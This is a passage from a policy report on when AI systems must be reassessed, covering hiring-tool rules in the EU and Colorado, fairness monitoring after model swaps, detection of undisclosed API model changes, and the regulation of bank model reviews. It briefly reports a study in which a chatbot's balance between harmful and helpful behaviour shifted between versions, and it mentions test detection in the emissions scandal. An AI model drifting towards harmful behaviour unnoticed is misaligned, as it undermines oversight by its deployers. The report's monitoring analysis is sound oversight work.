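Letting the tool reject candidates automatically is the clearest trigger in the EU. The vendor assessed a tool that helps recruiters decide, but the new version makes some decisions itself. This changes the intended purpose and removes a human check that the first assessment relied on. If the retailer makes this change without the vendor, the retailer can become the provider and have to do the conformity assessment.

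The same change makes little difference in Colorado. State law already covers a tool if its ranking affects the outcome of a hiring decision, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. The law has no stricter category for tools that decide alone. The vendor must notify the retailer if it changes the tool's intended use, but the law does not appear to require notice when the retailer makes the change for its own use.

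The retailer must explain the tool's role to rejected applicants within 30 days and, on request, offer a review by a trained person who can overturn the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Human review therefore happens after the rejection instead of before it, and only for people who ask. If the tool rejects 4,000 applicants and 2% request a review, a recruiter reads 80 applications instead of 4,000.

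The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require the retailer to describe the role of any human reviewers. Applicants could then learn that nobody had read their application, which might lead more of them to ask for a review.

Companies can still face discrimination claims in Colorado, despite the "Nothing" in its column. Under SB 26-189, compliance is no defence under other laws, and courts can divide the fault between developers and deployers. The law also generally voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discriminatory use of a hiring tool to the other party. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a major supplier of hiring software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against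 Black, female and older applicants. Companies therefore have a reason to test updates even where no AI law requires it.

#### A new country

Whether using the tool in a new country triggers a new review depends largely on how the vendor described the tool. Using it in Poland may change its intended purpose if the vendor's documents limit it to retail jobs in Ireland, but not if they cover retail jobs anywhere in the EU.

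The broader description avoids a new conformity assessment only if the original assessment covered that broader use. A vendor that claimed to cover the whole EU but tested only English-language CVs would have a gap in its original evidence, and the move to Poland would expose it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor would also have to decide whether a new language and different school qualifications are a significant change.

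### A model swap that leaves accuracy unchanged

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of monitoring matters. The vendor keeps a test set of 2,000 old applications, 1,000 each from group A and group B. Experienced recruiters judged 300 applicants in group A and 270 in group B suitable for an interview. The tool shortlists everyone who scores above a fixed limit.

The supplier then replaces the model. The new version shortlists the same 30% of group A, but the selection rate for group B falls from 27% to 22%.

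| Measure | Old model | New model | Would it reveal the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 92% | No |
| Accuracy for group B | 92% | 92% | No |
| Suitable group B applicants missed | 40 of 270 (15%) | 65 of 270 (24%) | Yes |
| Impact ratio for group B | 27 / 30 = 0.90 | 22 / 30 = 0.73 | Yes |

Accuracy stays the same because two changes cancel out. The old model wrongly shortlisted 40 unsuitable applicants from group B and missed 40 suitable ones, for a total of 80 errors. The new model wrongly shortlists only 15 but misses 65, which is also 80. The two kinds of error may seem interchangeable to the retailer, but 25 more suitable applicants lose an interview.

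Checking accuracy separately for each group would not be enough here, although it caught the problems in the earlier lending and X-ray examples. The vendor would have to compare selection rates or count the suitable applicants the tool misses. The impact ratio has dropped below the rough warning level of 0.8.

A comparison of individual decisions would reveal the change too. *RADE* (2026), a paper on deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose a different outcome:

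behavioural drift = requests with a different outcome / all requests tested

Suppose the new model changes only 50 of 2,000 decisions (2.5%), but all 50 changes move group B applicants off the shortlist. *RADE* treats this percentage as a guide to which requests need inspection, since an update can also improve outcomes. Here, 25 of the changes correct earlier mistakes and 25 create new ones.

The overall figure of 2.5% could easily be mistaken for noise. In the 2023 comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, the same model version gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again. Random variation should move applicants onto the shortlist as well as off it, so the one-sided pattern is a much stronger warning than the overall figure.

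Retesting old applications also reveals a drop in the selection rate sooner than waiting for new ones. If 200 people from group B apply each month, the lower rate means about 44 are shortlisted instead of 54, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 applicants before the swap and 1,000 after, chance alone would produce a drop this large only about 1% of the time. The retailer would need five months to receive that many new applications, while the vendor could run its test set on the day of the swap.

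Many companies do not know which group each applicant belongs to. They could follow Gao and colleagues and submit CVs that are identical except for the name, which requires no data about real applicants. But this test keeps schools and work history the same, so it would miss a model that penalises the schools most group B applicants attended.

Whether the swap requires a new assessment depends partly on what the vendor chose to measure. If its ISO/IEC 42001 criteria cover only accuracy, the lower impact ratio does not breach any limit they set. Under the EU AI Act, the lower ratio would weaken any argument that the swap did not affect compliance. Colorado's notice duty covers effects that the developer "reasonably should know" about, so never having tested selection rates might not excuse the vendor's failure to give notice.

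### Changes the supplier does not announce

In the cases so far, the vendor knew that the model had changed, but often it may not know. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 online access points to language models from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them.

Their method uses the probabilities a model calculates for each possible next piece of text. Every hour, they sent the model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely replies. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages over two consecutive periods of 24 measurements and looked for unusually large shifts.

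On average, the researchers found about one suspected change per access point every 14 months of observation. They found none at OpenAI's 19 access points, but 9 at the 14 run by Fireworks, a company that hosts other developers' models. When they asked about some of the changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details.

The study cannot show how many of these changes mattered to users. Its method detects changes in software and hardware as well as in the model, and some may have had no practical effect. An important change could also leave the first piece of text unaffected. But a vendor cannot judge whether a change is significant without knowing about it, and the providers' answers suggest that asking afterwards may not help.

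An unchanged model name is weak evidence that the model's behaviour is unchanged. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

None of the four sets of rules fully solves this problem. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act, the vendor still has to negotiate advance notice or detect the change itself. Colorado's notice duty covers component makers only if they designed, marketed, contracted or otherwise intended the component for use in such tools. A supplier that sells a general model under standard terms could fall outside that duty.

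Colorado's August draft would address part of the gap by requiring a company that builds an application on someone else's language model to obtain the legally required documentation from the model's developer and pass it on to customers. But if the developer has no duty to write such documents, the company may have nothing to obtain. The state revised the draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final version would appear only shortly before the rules took effect.

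The vendor can do more through its own tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block a model update until it meets set safety and performance standards. These checks work well if the supplier lets customers choose when to switch versions. If the supplier changes the model without changing its name, the vendor cannot block the update and can only detect it afterwards.

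The vendor would therefore also need to run its test set on a schedule, perhaps every week. *You've Changed* (2025) notes that randomness makes test results harder to interpret for software built on language models. The vendor could run each job application in the set several times at launch to learn how much the results normally vary, then investigate any later result outside that range.

Chauvin and colleagues' method could provide an early warning between these tests. They estimate that hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a method based on exam questions. Only 23% of the access points they could reach on one large platform returned the necessary probabilities, so a vendor would have to check for this when choosing a supplier. Most of the suspected changes affected models with downloadable weights. A vendor that uses such a model could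 also run its own copy and decide when to change it, but it would have to pay for and secure the hardware.

### Drift during a quiet year

Drift is harder to notice because even the supplier has nothing to announce. Suppose the tool gives high scores to clear, well-organised applications, which were once a reasonable sign of a careful worker. As more applicants use AI to write their CVs, almost every application becomes well organised, and the tool starts to rank people by details that have little to do with how well they would do the job.

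Running the old test set would not reveal this. Only the applicants have changed, so the model would give the same 2,000 applications the same scores as before. The vendor would have to compare recent applications with the old ones and ask recruiters to judge a fresh sample.

The EU's monitoring duty is the strongest requirement for drift in the table, but it depends on what the vendor chooses to measure. Colorado's definition of a material update covers new versions, patches and changes to settings or documents, so drift does not even trigger a notice.

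A year without incidents is weak evidence that a hiring tool still works. The retailer sees only how well the people it hired perform, and a suitable applicant who doesn't get an interview usually has no way of knowing that the tool made a mistake. A fixed yearly deadline, like those in Colorado's repealed law and New York City's law, applies even when nobody complains.

The retailer could look for these hidden errors by having recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications every three months without seeing the scores. If they found 5 suitable people among 100 such applicants at launch and 15 a year later, the tool would probably be missing more good applicants than before. All four sets of rules allow this check, but none specifically requires it.

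## Principles-based and prescriptive approaches compared

Lawyers and consultants often sort rules on reviewing AI systems into two kinds. Principles-based rules state an aim, such as keeping risk acceptable, and let the organisation choose the method and timing. Prescriptive rules set the steps, dates or limits.

Guidance can be hard to classify as principles-based or prescriptive. In 2011, US bank supervisors issued SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risks of models. The software company MathWorks calls it "principles-based", while IBM describes the guidance's replacement in 2026 as a move away from "prescriptive" reviews towards a "principles-based" focus. Both descriptions can be right, because MathWorks is describing the text and IBM is describing how examiners used it.

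### Three separate questions

The usual contrast runs three questions together:

- Is the rule binding?
- How closely does it fix the process, meaning the steps an organisation has to follow?
- Does it fix triggers or thresholds, meaning when a review is due or what result is good enough?

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, treat specificity as a spectrum and judge each requirement separately, because one law can be precise about reporting and vague about testing. They deliberately set aside whether a requirement is binding. For review rules, it also helps to separate the process from the triggers:

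| Rule | Is it binding? | How closely it fixes the process | Triggers and thresholds it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | No | Loosely: 72 outcomes to choose from | None |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | No | Moderately: the steps of ISO 31000 | None in the freely available text |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only through certification or a contract | Closely: criteria, treatment plans, audits, management reviews | Significant changes, but no interval |
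| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Moderately: four steps and an order of measures | Regular review, but no interval or risk level |
| FDA change plan | Optional, but binding once authorised | Closely: data, retraining, tests and updates | Pass marks that the manufacturer proposes and the FDA authorises |
| Canada's directive | Yes, for federal departments | Closely: a fixed questionnaire | Score thresholds and named changes, but no interval |
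| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies | Moderately: seven practices | Assessment before deployment, but no later interval |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes | Closely: a set formula for the audit | One year, but no minimum result |
| EU code of practice | No, but it is one way to show compliance with binding duties | Closely: framework, tests and Model Report | Six and 12 months, plus named events |
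| California's SB 53 | Yes | Loosely: developers write their own frameworks | Yearly review of the framework, report on release |

A rule's position on one question, such as whether it is binding, is a poor guide to its position on others, such as whether it sets deadlines. The EU code, which developers can choose whether to sign, sets a six-month deadline for updating risk reports. Article 9 sets no deadline, even though breaching it can lead to heavy fines. None of the ten rules sets a level of risk that every organisation must stay below.

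As the table helps show, the common claim that the NIST framework is principles-based and ISO/IEC 23894 more prescriptive is only partly true. The two do not differ in legal force, and Schuett and colleagues list both as examples of voluntary standards. ISO/IEC 23894 is more prescriptive about process, because it takes an organisation through the steps of ISO 31000 in order, while NIST lets it choose among outcomes. But NIST's Playbook offers more detailed suggestions on some subjects, such as when to deactivate a system. Neither document gives a lender a firm answer on whether to reassess its model every year or every five years. The labels would better fit a comparison between NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, which contains requirements that an auditor can check.

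### When it pays to decide in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, with standards, whose content a court or authority settles afterwards. A standard in this sense is an open-ended legal duty, such as a duty to review a system "regularly", and not a technical document like ISO/IEC 42001. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards usually cost more to use, because each company and whoever later judges it must work out what the duty means.

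If the costs of judging are left out, a rule is cheaper when:

number of companies > extra cost of writing the rule / saving per company

Suppose a regulator would spend €2 million on research to find the right review interval for credit models, but only €200,000 to write "regularly" instead. Each lender would spend €1,000 following the fixed interval, or €10,000 choosing and defending its own. (These figures are invented.) The fixed interval costs €1.8 million more to write but saves each lender €9,000, so it is cheaper overall if it applies to more than 200 lenders. The same saving for each of the twelve frontier developers on METR's list would total only €108,000.

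This supports fixed intervals for common tools such as credit models and open duties for a few unusual companies. But the calculation assumes that one interval suits every lender. A mortgage model may need less frequent reviews than a model for two-week loans. If a uniform interval made lenders spend an average of €5,000 each on unnecessary reviews, the saving would fall to €4,000 per lender and the rule would pay off only with more than 450 lenders.

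Kaplow also distinguishes when lawmakers settle a law's content from how complex they make it. New York City's one-year limit is a simple rule and Canada's scored questionnaire is a complicated one, but employers and departments can each read theirs before they act. A regulator could therefore set different intervals for mortgages and two-week loans and still tell each lender in advance what to do.

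The theory fits voluntary frameworks less well, because leaving a term undefined saves money only if someone defines it later. If a lender and an authority disagree about what "regular" means in Article 9, a court can eventually decide. Nobody has that role for the NIST framework, so the meaning of "periodic review" may stay open for as long as the framework exists.

### The paradoxes of principles

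Supporters of principles-based regulation praise its flexibility, while critics call it lax. Black (2008), in *Forms and paradoxes of principles-based regulation*, examines both views, mainly in relation to financial regulation. She distinguishes four types, including formal, in which the rulebook contains principles, and substantive, which depends on how regulators and companies behave. The difference between these two types resembles the difference between MathWorks' and IBM's descriptions of SR 11-7.

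Black also identifies seven paradoxes, which concern interpretation, communication, compliance, enforcement, internal management, ethics and trust. Three of them matter most for review triggers.

Requirements that leave companies free to decide how to comply can still lead them to behave alike. A lender that has to decide what "regular" means may copy its competitors, because a regulator is less likely to punish a common practice. If most lenders settle on twelve months, that becomes the fixed interval in practice, without any research into whether it is right.

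Companies may ignore a principle that nobody enforces, but if a regulator punishes honest mistakes about its meaning, they will ask for detailed rules. For example, the first fine under Article 9 for reviewing a model too rarely would show other lenders that the duty is enforced, but it would also lead many of them to ask for a specific review frequency.

A regulator that lets a vendor decide which changes are significant must trust the vendor to recognise the inconvenient ones. According to *Forms and paradoxes of principles-based regulation*, principles can help create trust, but only if its core elements already exist, and detailed rules do not necessarily avoid such paradoxes. For example, if a rule requires a review every January, an inspector can check that the review took place without trusting the vendor, but must still trust the vendor to have looked hard for problems.

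The 2008 financial crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation, according to Black (2010) in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*. But detailed rules did not do much better, so the crisis did not settle the argument between the two approaches.

### Starting with principles and moving to rules

For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers start mostly with high-level principles, have regulators and independent experts closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulators' own expertise. They recommend making the requirements more specific as good practices emerge. They note that US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, adopting a more principles-based approach from the 1990s after detailed rules had proved burdensome without preventing major accidents such as Three Mile Island.

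According to *From Principles to Rules*, how specific a requirement should be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far companies' interests match the public's. The paper concludes that requirements for testing dangerous capabilities should stay abstract for now, because the science is young. Requirements to report information can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it.

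Review triggers combine elements of both approaches. Nobody knows which score on a hacking test makes a model too dangerous, so a fixed threshold could easily be wrong. But a regulator can, without knowing this, require a new assessment when a developer gives its model a web browser, or a dated report every six months. By the paper's criteria, many triggers could therefore be rules already, even while the content of the assessment is left to principles. The EU code largely follows this pattern.

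Frontier developers' own policies have moved in the opposite direction, from numerical triggers to judgement. Schuett and colleagues would not necessarily object, since early rules can turn out to be wrong. But their advice depends on combining principles with close oversight, which the Commission's small evaluation unit may struggle to provide.

Their argument also doesn't transfer easily to the vendor of a hiring tool. They assume that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few and rich. A vendor with ten employees is much less able to cope with it, and its risks are usually better understood, so specific rules suit it better.

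The authors also expect requirements to become more specific at each level, from legislation to regulation to voluntary standards. The draft European standard prEN 18228 is only partly more specific than Article 9, because both leave the provider to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

### Fifteen years of model reviews in US banks

Banks used statistical models to decide on loans long before the current AI rules existed, so bank supervision is the longest-running test of these ideas. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7.

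The core of the guidance is validation, in which people who did not build the model and do not depend on it check whether it works. It has three elements:

- **Conceptual soundness:** Validators examine the design, data and assumptions.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** The bank checks that the model still suits its products, customers and market, and compares it with other models.
- **Outcomes analysis:** The bank compares predictions with what happened, for example by checking how many borrowers defaulted.

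Monitoring includes overrides, the cases in which staff reject the model's advice. Under the guidance, overrides that consistently improve results are often a sign that the model needs revision. For example, loan officers might override 100 of the model's recommendations in a year and turn out to be right in 70 of those cases. Noticing drift this way takes little extra work because the bank already records the decisions.

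The guidance is unusually clear about timing for a voluntary document. Banks should review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted", and should "also" validate material changes. The "also" means that a bank should validate a material change without waiting for the next yearly review. ISO/IEC 42001 is less clear because it uses "or" between scheduled assessments and those prompted by changes. However, the banking guidance doesn't define "material", and it lets each bank decide how often to do full validations.

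#### How guidance became an expectation

SR 11-7 carried no penalties of its own, but it gained force because supervisors used it too. The San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) describes it as intended for supervisors assessing how banks manage model risk. Banks and their suppliers came to rely on it heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Leung's compliance blog post *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (2026) reports that examiners treated the guidance like a rule and cited banks for failing to validate models annually.

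If so, examiners demanded more than the text required. The yearly review only had to establish whether the model still worked and whether earlier validation was sufficient, and it could simply confirm the earlier work. To illustrate with invented figures, a bank with 50 models would spend 100 working days a year on reviews that take two days each, but 1,500 on full validations that take 30 days each. In 2025, the OCC stated that its guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year, which suggests that some people had read it that way.

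This is an example of Black's interpretation paradox, in which a general text can acquire a precise meaning that nobody wrote down. A bank that read only the guidance would have underestimated what its examiner might expect.

#### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three elements of validation but drops the yearly review.

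| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Every model at least once a year | Frequency depends on the model, its purpose and practical limits |
| Changes to a model | Validate material changes | How often and how much a model changes affects when to validate it |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences of wrong or misused outputs | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
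| Effect of not following it | Examiners used it to assess banks | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

A bank can still face action if poor management of its models breaks the law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The agencies have therefore kept a broad binding duty but removed the date that made compliance easy to check.

The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes it to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in technology. It doesn't report how many failing models the yearly reviews caught or how many hours they wasted, so it offers little basis for judging whether the yearly schedule was useful. The bulletin also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

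The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". In November, the OCC (2026) released a framework that helps examiners assess how banks use this technology, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework leaves much to examiners' judgement, and the OCC expects to update it regularly. Newsroom America reports that the framework is a resource for examiners and does not create new expectations for banks. The history of SR 11-7 suggests that such a document can still come to function as a set of expectations once examiners start using it.

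#### The British version

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), falls between the two approaches. It took effect in May 2024 and sets out five principles for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Banks sort their models into tiers by risk, and the tier determines how often they revalidate a model. SS1/23 sets no single revalidation interval, but it expects banks to assess themselves against the principles at least once a year and to make a named senior manager responsible. A bank could follow it and leave a low-tier model without revalidation for several years, provided it had justified the tier.

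### Arguments for and against fixed triggers

The usual objection to fixed triggers, that they become outdated, is a good argument against technical thresholds but a weaker one against dates. Models have advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, whereas a yearly review makes as much sense for a new type of model as for an old one. Open principles can also become outdated. The 2026 bank guidance contains hardly any fixed numbers, yet the agencies still considered generative AI too new for it to cover.

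A fixed trigger, such as a clear date, does little to make duties predictable if the scope of the law is vague, as it is in New York City.

Both prescriptive rules and vague duties can be expensive for small firms. A yearly validation costs a community bank with a few models proportionately more than it costs a large bank, which is a reason to exempt the smaller bank or let it do a shorter review. In the earlier example, a lender spends €10,000 on interpreting the word "regularly". A large bank can easily afford that, but a small lender might skip the advice and guess. Kaplow expects people to comply more closely with a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A short, fixed list of requirements with a light review may therefore suit small firms better than either a long rulebook or a broad principle.

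Companies can also game thresholds. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected official tests and reduced their pollution only during them. In Canada, a department could look for one more mitigation point to move its system into a lower impact level. Letting companies set their own thresholds has the same weakness, because they can choose lenient ones. Gaming a public threshold at least leaves traces, such as a cluster of systems just below it.

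The objection that fixed review dates encourage box-ticking is harder to answer. A bank could meet the 2011 guidance with a yearly memo confirming last year's validation, and Anthropic abandoned its three-month schedule over a similar concern. But removing the date does not guarantee better reviews, since the five-year policy that satisfied the NIST framework was also box-ticking. A more promising remedy is to specify part of each review's content, for instance by requiring a comparison of new results with those from the first assessment.

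The bank case is the clearest evidence of how much principles depend on the supervisor. SR 11-7's text did not change between 2011 and its withdrawal, but its effect in practice depended on what examiners asked for. In August 2026, the OCC and FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). A credit model that wrongly rejects self-employed applicants may pose little financial risk to the bank, so examiners now have less reason to ask about it, although other laws still protect applicants from discrimination.

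Fixed rules still need a supervisor to enforce them, but they make weak supervision easier to detect. New York City set a precise deadline, yet its enforcement department missed most of the potential violations that state auditors later identified. The auditors could check the same companies because the law required public audits with dates. If the city had required only "appropriate" audits, the auditors would have had to establish what "appropriate" meant before they could criticise anyone.

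### Mixed designs

Legislators do not have to choose one approach for a whole law. They can combine a general duty with a minimum list of triggers, for example:

> The provider reassesses a system whenever its risks may have changed materially, and in any case within 12 months of the last assessment; before changing the model, the intended purpose or the level of automation; within 30 days after a monitored measure crosses a preset limit; and after a serious incident.

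The words "in any case" make the list a minimum. In the earlier hiring example, a vendor that chose to switch to the new model would have to reassess the tool first. If the supplier replaced the model without notice, the vendor would have to act once it saw the impact ratio fall to 0.73, if it had set a limit of 0.8. Slow drift that crossed no limit would still be reviewed within a year. Use in a new country might not match any item on the list, but the general duty would cover it if the risks changed materially.

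Companies may treat the minimum as their whole duty, as Black's compliance paradox suggests. A vendor that retrains its model every week would also have to complete 52 assessments a year. The legislator could avoid this repetition by exempting changes that an authority has approved in advance, as the FDA does with change plans. In Kaplow's terms, such a plan settles the content of the law beforehand for a single device, so the regulator doesn't need one rule for all devices. However, experts have to examine every plan, which may be feasible for medical devices but hardly for every hiring tool.

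A law that sets a default review interval but lets companies deviate from it needs fewer experts. It could require a review every year unless the company publishes its reasons for choosing another interval. California allows similar deviations for the summaries of risks from internal use that companies must submit every three months, but neither the summaries nor the schedules have to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether most companies deviate.

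Risk tiers, as in SS1/23, let a regulator require more frequent reviews of models whose errors would do more harm. The main risk is then misclassification, since a bank that places a model in too low a tier can review it less often. Independently checking the tiers would take much less work than checking every review.

None of these designs specifies who sets the limit for a monitored measure. A vendor that chose an impact ratio of 0.5 would rarely have to reassess its tool, even if the tool became much less fair. If regulators lack the evidence to set a limit, they could publish the limits that companies choose. A retailer comparing two hiring tools could then see that one vendor reassesses its tool at 0.8 and the other at 0.5.
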